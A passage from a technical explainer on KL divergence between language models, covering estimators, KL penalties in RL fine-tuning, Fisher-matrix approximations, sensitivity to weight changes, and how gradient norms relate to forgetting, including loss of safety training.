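Here y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. The formula sums the next-token KL over every position in an answer sampled from π, then averages this sum over many answers. The forward version swaps the two models, so its answers are sampled from π0.

Papers report KL divergence either per token or per answer, and the two figures can look very different for the same pair of models. For example, a KL of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token answer. At 60 nats, an answer sampled from the fine-tuned model is typically about 10²⁶ times as likely under that model as under the reference model.

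### Computing it

Measuring KL on a set of texts requires running both models on the same tokens. A single pass through a transformer gives a prediction at every position, so a 500-token text supplies 500 prefixes. Applying the softmax to both sets of logits and computing the sum over the whole vocabulary gives the KL at each position, and the final measure is the average over positions and texts. For the KL of whole answers, the texts must be answers sampled from the model that comes first in the KL expression.

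The sum over the vocabulary adds little arithmetic. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that producing the logits already takes far more operations per vocabulary entry than comparing them does. Memory is a bigger obstacle because vocabularies have around 100,000 tokens. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), production RL systems keep only the probabilities of the top few tokens (typically 20 at most) and the total probability of the rest.

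Treating "the rest" as one token never raises the KL and can lower it a lot. If we keep A in the toy example and combine B and C, the forward KL for the tripled C falls from 0.126 to 0.082. For the nearly dropped C, it falls from 0.597 to 0.028, because the change in C is hidden in its combined probability with B. The problem is usually much smaller when we keep 20 tokens out of 100,000, but it affects the rare outputs that forward KL is good at detecting. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) partly fixes this by computing the top tokens' terms exactly and sampling one token to stand in for the others. The resulting estimate is correct on average and, under some conditions, less noisy than one that relies on a sampled token alone.

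### Estimating it from sampled tokens

The cheapest method uses only the token that the model actually sampled at each position, so it needs one probability from each model. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post that most RL libraries still follow, compares three ways of doing this. For a token sampled from π, let r = π0/π be the ratio of its two probabilities. The estimators of the reverse KL are

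$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

The average of k1 is the reverse KL by definition, so k1 is unbiased. But k1 is noisy because its values can be positive or negative. It is negative for every token that became less likely, even though a KL divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative, but it is somewhat biased. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Since r averages 1 under π, the added term averages zero and k3 is also unbiased. The added term also ensures that k3 is never negative.

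On the toy with C tripled, tokens A, B and C give k1 values of −0.336, 0 and 1.099, and k3 values of 0.064, 0 and 0.432. Averaging with the fine-tuned model's probabilities gives the first two columns of numbers below, and the last two repeat the exercise for the nearly dropped C:

| Estimator | C tripled: mean | Standard deviation | C nearly dropped: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
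| k1 | 0.161 | 0.63 | 0.106 | 0.09 |
| k2 | 0.209 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| k3 | 0.161 | 0.18 | 0.106 | 9.9 |

With C tripled, k3 is clearly the best estimator. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 120 sampled tokens with k3 and about 1,500 with k1. Schulman's tests on pairs of normal distributions gave similar results. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 rose from 0.2% at that KL to 25% at a true KL of 0.5. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

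When fine-tuning nearly eliminates token C, k3 is by far the worst estimator. Token C has r = 1000 and contributes a k3 value of 992, but it appears on average only once in 10,000 sampled tokens. A sample of 1,000 tokens will most likely contain no C and give an estimate of about 0.007, roughly one-fifteenth of the true value. If the sample contains one C, the estimate jumps to about 1. The estimates still average to the true value over many samples, but no single estimate from a sample of ordinary size comes close to it.

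The k3 estimator can also vary much more than k1 with real models. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 already trained on film reviews, fine-tuned it with DPO to write positive ones, and estimated the KL between the two models from 4,000 sampled answers to each of 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, k1 gave a mean of 6.76 per answer with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They applied k3 to the probability of the whole answer, whereas RL libraries usually apply it to each token and sum the results, which keeps the ratios less extreme. The most extreme k3 values came from negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but very unlikely under the fine-tuned one. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's lower mean to numerical instability, though missing a few very rare answers would also lower it.

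They propose sampling the answers but computing the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position. This gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and it can't be negative. They also claimed to prove that it is never noisier than k1, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the three original researchers, disproves this with a counterexample. The exact calculation can be noisier when the randomness it removes would have cancelled variation elsewhere in the answer. It still had lower variance for every pair of models they tested, so it is the sensible default where memory allows.

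All three sampled estimators depend on where the tokens came from. The documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model itself, and that on any other text it estimates neither KL. In the toy example with C tripled, applying the k3 formula to tokens from the original model gives 0.088, while the forward KL is 0.126 and the reverse KL is 0.161. Applying k3 to a fixed SFT dataset likewise gives a number that estimates neither KL.

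### KL as a penalty

Unlike logging the KL, adding a KL penalty affects training, because the training program subtracts β times the reverse KL from the reward. The developers choose the coefficient β. Training on the reward moves the model away from the reference model, and the penalty counteracts this.

According to Lambert, the first project to fine-tune language models with RL from human feedback set a target KL and adjusted the penalty weight β by at most 2% per update until the run reached it. The final KL of such a run mostly reflects the target. Developers later moved to a small fixed β, and many recent recipes have no KL penalty. The large Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, for example, were trained without one. In Lambert's TMax project, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Developers can still log the KL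 in runs without a penalty, where it serves only as a measurement.

A penalty also needs more from an estimator than a measurement does. Training uses the gradient of the KL, and an estimator can have the right average but the wrong gradient. The difficulty is that π generates the text on which the program estimates the KL. Changing the weights changes the value k of the estimate on a given answer, and it also changes which answers π generates. The full gradient has a term for each:

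$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi(y|x)]$$

Programs that add the estimate to the loss get only the first term. Programs that subtract it from the reward get only the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what each placement does with k1 and k3, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with each of the four combinations:

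| Combination | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient averages out to zero for the same reason that an RL gradient does when all advantages are equal, so the penalty adds noise but does not, on average, pull the model toward the pretrained one. Using k3 in the reward is worse, because the minus sign makes the penalty push the forward KL up. For the toy model that has nearly dropped C, the average update makes C even rarer. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses to high bias and variance, and this upward push on the forward KL seems likely to be part of the cause.

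k3 in the loss is the choice that GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, made common. It trains stably, but it penalises something other than what its users usually intend. For the nearly dropped C, the average pull to bring C back is over 100 times as strong as under the reverse KL. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues measured a lower forward KL in models trained this way than in models trained with k1 in the reward.

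The models with k1 in the reward nevertheless scored higher. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss on mathematics, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not cover. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. The researchers found that neither forward KL nor the variety of the models' outputs explained the gap. Raising β lowered scores in both settings, and in a separate experiment on predicting the behaviour of code, training without a penalty worked best. The study is therefore good evidence about which implementations to avoid, but weaker evidence that the penalty helps.

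It leaves out k2, which has a biased value but gives the correct gradient when used in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* tested all three estimators on a different kind of language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, and only k2 gave stable and effective training. So k2 may be a good estimator to train with, even though it is the worst of the three for measuring a large KL.

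### Why two reported values may not be comparable

Two KL measurements can differ because they use different directions or because they take their prefixes from different text. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model write code in 80% of its answers, up from 1%. Suppose also that its predictions change by 1 nat per token inside code and hardly at all elsewhere. The average is then about 0.8 nats per token over the fine-tuned model's own text and about 0.01 over the reference model's text. Fixed text, such as web pages or the fine-tuning data, would give other values. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the KL that its method penalises, which is measured on the changed model's text, from a diagnostic measured on the reference model's text. The paper warns that the diagnostic misses some of the change in which prefixes the model reaches.

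The reference model may not be the pretrained one. Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 that had already been fine-tuned once, so their KL of 6.76 leaves out whatever that first round changed. When training has several stages, the KLs of the stages don't add up to the KL of the whole. If the toy model moves from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and then to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the forward KL is 0.126 for the first step and 0.102 for the second, but 0.432 from start to finish. Some recent RL methods measure the divergence from the copy of the model that generated the latest batch of answers. That copy may be only a few updates old, so a small KL from it doesn't show how far the model has moved from the start.

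The KL also depends on the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the forward KL for the tripled C is 0.219 instead of 0.126, though the weights are the same. The temperature also affects which answers a model samples, and so which prefixes enter the average.

The total KL per answer depends on the answer's length. RL often makes answers longer, which raises the total even if the KL per token stays the same. The average KL per token depends on how the answers are weighted. If one answer has 10 tokens at 1 nat per token and another has 990 tokens at 0.1, averaging over all the tokens gives 0.11, while averaging within each answer first gives 0.55.

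The KL divergence sums over the vocabulary, so both models must have the same one. Fine-tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged unless someone adds tokens, but models from different families usually have different vocabularies. Even when each pretrained model shares a vocabulary with its fine-tuned version, KL per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. One family may split an answer into 200 tokens and another into 250, so 60 nats per answer would be 0.30 nats per token in the first family and 0.24 in the second. Dividing the total KL by the number of bytes of text instead of tokens avoids this difference.

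### Typical values

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) report the broadest set of figures in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and computed the logarithm of the probability each model gives to each whole passage. These 10,000 numbers form the model's log-likelihood vector. The researchers estimated the KL between any two models as half the variance, across passages, of the difference between their vectors. The method never compares individual tokens, so it works for models with different tokenizers.

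| Models compared | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in pretraining | 0.067 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
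| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

A typical fine-tuned model is less than half as far from its base model as two random models of the same type are from each other. But the mean for fine-tuning is 1.5, almost four times the median, so a few models must have moved very far. An earlier version of the study, *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025), gives medians of 0.32 for 25 Mistral pairs and 0.20 for 20 Llama 3 pairs.

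At roughly four bytes per token, 0.40 bits per byte would be about 1.1 nats per token, but that figure probably shouldn't be taken literally. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives the rule that KL in either direction is about half the variance of the log-ratio by assuming that the log-ratio is small everywhere. In the toy example with C tripled, the rule gives 0.092, somewhat below both KLs. With C nearly dropped, it gives 2.2, while the true values are 0.597 and 0.106. The passages average 972 bytes, so by this rule a KL of 0.40 bits per byte implies a standard deviation of about 23 nats in the log-ratio between passages, which isn't small. The passages also come from the Pile rather than from either model.

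The result for 8-bit rounding is another reason for caution. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, yet here it produces a slightly larger KL divergence in the typical model than fine-tuning does. The two figures come from different sets of models, which may explain part of this result. The order of the rows in the table is probably more reliable than the values. A second random sample of Pile passages gave almost the same results for one model's checkpoints (a correlation of 0.99), but Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text.

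Over a whole passage, 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats, or 40 times the 6.76 nats per answer that Amini and colleagues found after DPO. The two numbers come from different texts, lengths, reference models and methods, so the factor of 40 doesn't mean much.

During RL, the shape of the KL curve is often more informative than its level. Lambert shows the public log of a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B that started directly from the base model and used no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated without a clear trend. Lambert considers this a healthy run and says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

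## Why equal changes in weights produce unequal changes in output

A weight change can be large by displacement but small by KL divergence, or the reverse, as the swapped hidden units and the zeroed weights in OLMo-7B showed. For small changes, a formula connects the two measures and shows that KL divergence depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its length.

### From a weight change to a KL divergence

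Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, derive the formula for a training method that limits how much each RL update changes the model's predictions. Write Δ for the change in the weights, with one entry per weight. A multiplier a applies part of that change, so a = 0 gives the reference model and a = 1 the fully changed one. At one prefix, token i has probability p_i under the reference model and p_i(a) at multiplier a. The forward KL is then

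$$K(a) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_i(a)}$$

At a = 0 the two models are identical, so K is zero. Its slope there is −Σ p_i′(0), where the prime means the derivative with respect to a. Some tokens are gaining probability and others are losing it, but the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gains and losses cancel and the slope is zero too. The second derivative doesn't vanish:

$$K''(0) = \sum_i \frac{p_i'(0)^2}{p_i}$$

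A smooth function that starts at zero with zero slope is about ½a²K″(0) for small a. To bring in the weights, let s_i be the vector of derivatives of ln p_i with respect to every weight. This is the training gradient with its sign reversed, for the case where token i is the correct one. Along Δ, p_i changes at the rate p_i·s_iᵀΔ. Substituting this and averaging over prefixes gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\, s_i s_i^\top\Big]$$

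The Fisher matrix, F, has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to write out, so Zhang and colleagues get ΔᵀFΔ from the logits instead. At a temperature of 1, the KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. The formula uses the variance because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the logit changes matter.

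*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) writes the Fisher matrix as a product that separates two sources of sensitivity:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J\big]$$

J holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. The middle matrix, which *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) calls the softmax Fisher matrix, determines how much a change in the logits changes the probabilities the softmax produces. A weight change can therefore have little effect on the output because it barely changes the logits, or because it changes them when the model is already nearly certain of the next token.

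In the three-token toy model, whose weights are its logits, an SGD step with B as the correct token and a learning rate of 0.1 changes the logits by (−0.07, 0.08, −0.01). Half the weighted variance of these changes is 0.00178, close to the exact forward KL of 0.00183 and reverse KL of 0.00187. Both directions share this second-order approximation, so the choice between them matters only for larger changes.

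### The same length in different directions

Suppose a model has two weights and its Fisher matrix has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by 0.1 gives ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005, which is 100 times smaller. The second weight would have to move by 1.0 to produce a KL of 0.5 on its own.

Equal changes in a single logit can also produce unequal changes in output. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", and fine-tuning raises the logit of "yes" by 1. If "yes" started at a probability of 0.5, it rises to 0.73 and the KL divergence is 0.12 nats. If it started at 0.99, it rises only to 0.996 and the KL divergence is about 0.004 nats, because "yes" already had nearly all the probability.

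For one step of SGD, Δ is −αg, where α is the learning rate and g the gradient, so the KL is about ½α²gᵀFg. The gradient norm fixes the length of the step, but F also depends on its direction. In the toy model, the gradient norm is 1.07 if the correct token is B and 1.16 if it is C. At a learning rate of 0.1, however, the step for B gives a KL of 0.0018 and the step for C only 0.0012. Much of the longer step goes into the logit of C, which has a probability of just 0.1 and so counts for little in the variance. (With Adam, the actual update has to replace αg.)

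The formula is quadratic, so doubling a small step quadruples its KL. Zhang and colleagues use this to control training. They predict the KL of a proposed update before applying it, and if the prediction is four times the allowed amount, they halve the update. In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they compared this with giving every update the same length relative to the weights:

| Limit on each update | Accuracy on competition mathematics, steps 700–800 |
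|---|---|
| Fixed relative length, no KL control | 70.3% |
| KL of 0.0015 | 63.4% |
| KL of 0.00015 | 71.0% |
| KL falling from 0.0002 to 0.00002 | 71.5% |

Each row averages only two runs, so the gap of about one point between fixed length and the better KL limits may be noise. An overly loose KL limit clearly did more harm than fixing the length.

The quadratic form also explains why the KLs of successive steps don't add up to the KL of the whole run. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with a KL of 0.00002 nats from the model just before it, and F stays constant. As with path length, the result depends on the directions of the steps. If the steps are identical, the total weight change is 100 times that of one step, so the KL is 10,000 times as large, or 0.2 nats. If their directions are unrelated, the KL is about 0.002 nats. If each step undoes the one before, the KL is zero.

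### Directions that KL barely registers

Large networks have many insensitive directions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the vast majority of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues are vanishingly small in typical networks. Each eigenvalue is the sensitivity along one of the matrix's own axes, like the 100 and the 1 above. Fine-tuning can therefore move the weights far along these insensitive directions with almost no effect on KL, at least until the move is too long for the approximation to hold.

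*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that keeping the weight change small is not enough to prevent outputs from changing on other inputs. The theorem applies to models that gradient descent fits to a few examples with a squared-error loss. A linear model with two weights illustrates the idea. Its output is the sum of each weight times the matching input. To raise the output on the input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent makes the shortest change that works, which is (1, 0). This also raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. The change (1, −0.75) is longer, 1.25 instead of 1, but it fits the example equally well and leaves the output on (0.6, 0.8) unchanged.

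For general models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the unwanted change in a model's outputs on other inputs. The bound grows with the overlap between the weight directions that the fine-tuning examples use and those to which those outputs are sensitive. They tested the idea on linear and simple non-linear models, not on language models. The bound gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, so it seems more relevant to small edits than to an SFT run on thousands of examples.

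Sensitivity also varies between the layers of one model. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored each layer of several Llama models by the average squared derivative per weight on mathematics and code examples. In the two smaller models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights, the scores were generally high in the early layers, fell in deeper layers and rose again at the end.

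These scores come from the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the tokens in a dataset in place of tokens sampled from the model. It can differ a lot from the Fisher matrix itself. In the toy model, the Fisher matrix's diagonal entries add up to 0.46. If the dataset always has B as the next token, the empirical version's add up to 1.14. The empirical scores measure how sensitive the loss on the dataset is to changes in the weights, which is related to the KL but not the same.

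Sensitivity also depends on the choice of text. F is an average over prefixes, so a direction can be insensitive on one kind of text and sensitive on another. Pang and colleagues used an easily computed proxy for the Fisher score to find layers that were sensitive on the target task. They trained LoRA adapters only in those layers and compared this with adapters in every layer. On the 3-billion-weight Llama, average accuracy on three commonsense benchmarks fell from 59.1% to 58.1% with adapters in the sensitive layers, and to 43.8% with adapters in every layer. Mathematics scores were also slightly better when only the sensitive layers had adapters. Fewer adapted layers may explain part of the difference, but it also matters that layers sensitive on the target task needn't be sensitive on commonsense questions.

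### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula keeps only the quadratic term, and the terms it drops can push the true KL either way. The yes/no example has an exact answer, so the error is easy to see:

| Starting probability of "yes" | Change in its logit | Exact KL | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | +1 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | −3 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
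| 0.99 | +13 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

If the probability starts at 0.99, raising the logit soon has little effect because the probability can't exceed 1, so the estimate is far too high. Lowering the logit makes the model less certain and therefore more sensitive to further changes, so the estimate is far too low.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested the approximation on real models by adding random noise to the weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every weight, the predicted KL is ½σ² times the sum of F's diagonal entries. This sum is also the average squared gradient norm of single tokens that the model itself samples, so gradient norms do reveal something about KL when the direction is random. (The batch gradient norm in a training log is a different quantity and can't stand in for it.)

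In 126 tests across 15 combinations of model and text, with KLs between 0.001 and 0.05 nats per token, Felicio found that the measured KL was typically 0.986 times the prediction and never more than 11% off. Below 0.25 nats, the error stayed within 15%. Above 2 nats, the measured KL was typically 1.4 times the prediction. The limits that Zhang and colleagues put on single updates are far inside the accurate range. A whole fine-tuning run may fall outside it, and because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions, 0.25 nats is at best a rough guide.

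Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a close relative of the formula on actual fine-tuning. They predicted the rise in the loss on pretraining text as

$$L(\theta_0+\Delta) - L(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of that loss along the direction of Δ. The formula assumes that pretraining has left the slope of the loss close to zero. In models with 60 million weights that they fine-tuned on code, it was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher ones it usually predicted too large a rise, the opposite of the error that Felicio found with large random noise.

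### Why KL can't be converted into a distance

Even where the quadratic formula is accurate, we can use it to calculate the KL from Δ and F, but not the length of Δ from the KL and F. With F = diag(100, 1), a KL of 0.005 could come from a move of 0.01 in the first weight, a move of 0.1 in the second, or many combinations of the two. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, Δ must be at least √(2·KL/λ) long, which is 0.01 here. There is no maximum length if moving the weights in some direction has no effect on the outputs.

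The distance between two sets of weights also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Breach in the Shield* (2025) points out that rescaling a model's parameters can change norm-based measures without changing the function the model computes. For example, a hidden unit might pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Its incoming and outgoing weights could both be 1, or they could be 10 and 0.1, and the unit would compute the same thing. Doubling its output by changing the outgoing weight means moving that weight by 1 in the first version and by 0.1 in the second, but the KL divergence is the same in both.

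### Longer pretraining makes models more sensitive

Different models can also respond differently to moves of equal length. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this by fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on instruction following and about 2% on the ARC science questions. Overall, it did no better than the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They did not see this decline in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

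Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise of the same size to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. The rise in perplexity understates the effect on the loss, because longer-trained models start from a lower perplexity, where the same rise in loss produces a smaller rise in perplexity.

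Fine-tuning on mathematics, code and question answering gave the same pattern when the learning rate was the same for every model. Springer and colleagues used the fixed learning rate as a stand-in for weight changes of equal size, but did not formally justify this choice. The stand-in is reasonable with Adam, because the learning rate largely sets the length of each step. Lower learning rates reduced the damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

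*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that much of the added sensitivity comes from the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Sharpness usually means the curvature of the loss, but the paper measures it as the average KL after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight. In a model with 3 billion weights, this noise moves the weights a distance of about 0.55 in a random direction, so the measure is very nearly the average KL of a move of fixed length. In a model with 14 million weights, which is small enough to calculate the curvature itself, this measure and the curvature rose and fell together.

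Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout pretraining for 500 steps each and tested them on six general benchmarks. For SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point as sharpness.

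They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that proving the cause would require repeating part of the pretraining with a different schedule. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) had already compared schedules directly, by pretraining models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights with and without lowering the learning rate. In the 1-billion-weight models, lowering it made the loss two to three times as sharp. It also gave better base models, but after SFT the models with a constant learning rate scored higher than the best of the others, by 0.3 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion. Across the 1-billion-weight models, sharpness and the score after SFT had a correlation of −0.71, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only seven schedules. The scores also include skills that SFT is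 supposed to improve, so they don't measure forgetting alone.

The learning rate can't fully explain the differences in sensitivity. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of training length and learning rate are hard to separate.

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They pretrained 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code until the models reached the same fine-tuning loss. The loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model. The SAM models also had lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning,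 as the formula predicts.

At a larger scale, they continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the standard optimizer. The SAM version started out slightly worse, averaging 42.9 instead of 43.2 on a set of benchmarks. Its average then dropped 31% less than the standard version's after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less after fine-tuning on another and 35% less after fine-tuning on general instructions. The drop was no smaller after fine-tuning on music data.

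## Do gradient norms predict forgetting?

Text that a model considers unlikely produces large gradients, so it seems reasonable to expect more forgetting from a run with large gradient norms. For a single small step, a simple formula gives the damage, and the norm is only part of it. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on some old task and g_new the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. An SGD step moves the weights by −αg_new, where α is the learning rate, so to first order the old task's loss changes by

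$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$$

The inner product g_oldᵀg_new is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two gradients' entries. If it is negative, the step raises the old task's loss.

### One step's effect on an old task

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of its old loss, g_old, is (1, 0). A new gradient g_new of (0, 10) has a norm of 10, but its inner product with g_old is zero, so a training step with learning rate α doesn't change the old loss to first order. A new gradient of (−0.1, 0) has a norm of only 0.1, but it raises the old loss by 0.1α. Reversing its sign keeps the norm the same but lowers the old loss by 0.1α. The norm only limits the size of the first-order change, which can't exceed α‖g_old‖‖g_new‖.

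Long steps can also do harm that the first-order formula misses. If the old loss has a curvature of 1 along the second weight and none along the first, the full changes are:

| New gradient | Norm | Change in old loss, α = 0.001 | Change in old loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | +0.00005 | +0.5 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | +0.0001 | +0.01 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.0001 | −0.01 |

At the low learning rate, (−0.1, 0) does more harm than (0, 10), but at the high one, (0, 10) does fifty times as much harm as (−0.1, 0). Averaged over all the pretraining data, g_old should be close to zero, as Watts and colleagues assumed in their formula for the rise in pretraining loss. That leaves mainly the curvature term, which grows with the square of the step length. So under SGD there is a case for treating a large gradient norm as a warning of forgetting.

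The first-order formula is easier to test on single old questions, whose gradients are usually not zero. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, using five Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion weights and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained each model on the questions it had got wrong, then counted how many of the questions it had got right were now wrong. Among the old questions with negative inner products, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the least negative third. Models forgot more of the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and question set, though in one the gap was only 12.6% against 11.1%.

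The same fine-tuning run affected every old question in such a comparison, so the run's gradient norms can't explain why the model forgot some and kept others. But conflict between the tasks may be only part of the explanation. The inner product also grows with the length of the old question's gradient, which is large when the model gave the right answer only a modest probability, and those answers are the easiest for fine-tuning to turn wrong. Ranking the questions by the cosine of the angle between the gradients would remove the effect of length.

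The inner product has one term per weight, so Yang and colleagues could also sort the weights by the sign of their terms. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, 47.7% of the weights had positive terms, which added up to 692, and 52.3% had negative terms, which added up to −1,851. The researchers then froze every weight with a negative term and trained only the others. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B learned 189 new MMLU questions instead of 127, and forgot none instead of 193. However, the rule needs the old questions during training, and the researchers measured forgetting on those same questions.

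The inner product totals don't seem comparable between models. On MMLU, the total was −62,147 for Llama 3.2 1B and −1,159 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet the Llama model forgot a smaller share of its old questions (17.0% against 21.4%). Unlike the gradient norm, the inner product isn't in ordinary training logs, because computing it requires old-task data and an extra backward pass.

### High-norm examples and the loss of safety training

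The best evidence that gradient norms predict some kind of forgetting comes from the norms of individual training examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how models lose their safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. They used the safety-trained (or "aligned") versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and took their fine-tuning data from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Before any fine-tuning, they computed the gradient norm of each example. They then fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples with the highest norms, with norms closest to the median, or chosen at random. They kept the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the optimizer (AdamW) the same each time.

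They measured safety in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answers unsafely, as judged by another model. The VISAGE score is based on attack success rates after small changes to the weights in 100 random directions. A higher score means the model stays safe under more of these changes.

| Model | Training examples | VISAGE | Share kept | Attack success |
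|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (aligned model) | 78.5 | | 2.1% |
| | Highest norms | 48.8 | 62% | 18.4% |
| | Random | 57.0 | 73% | 12.7% |
| | Near the median | 65.5 | 83% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (aligned model) | 67.7 | | 3.2% |
| | Highest norms | 48.9 | 72% | 15.1% |
| | Random | 52.8 | 78% | 9.8% |
| | Near the median | 59.3 | 88% | 4.9% |

The ordering is the same in both models and on both measures. Adam steps are about the same length whatever the gradient norm, so the high-norm examples probably caused forgetting through the direction of the updates rather than their length.

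The results for low-norm examples come from a different experiment, in which Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They averaged the scores over the stages of training:

| Model | Training examples | Attack success | TruthfulQA | Task average |
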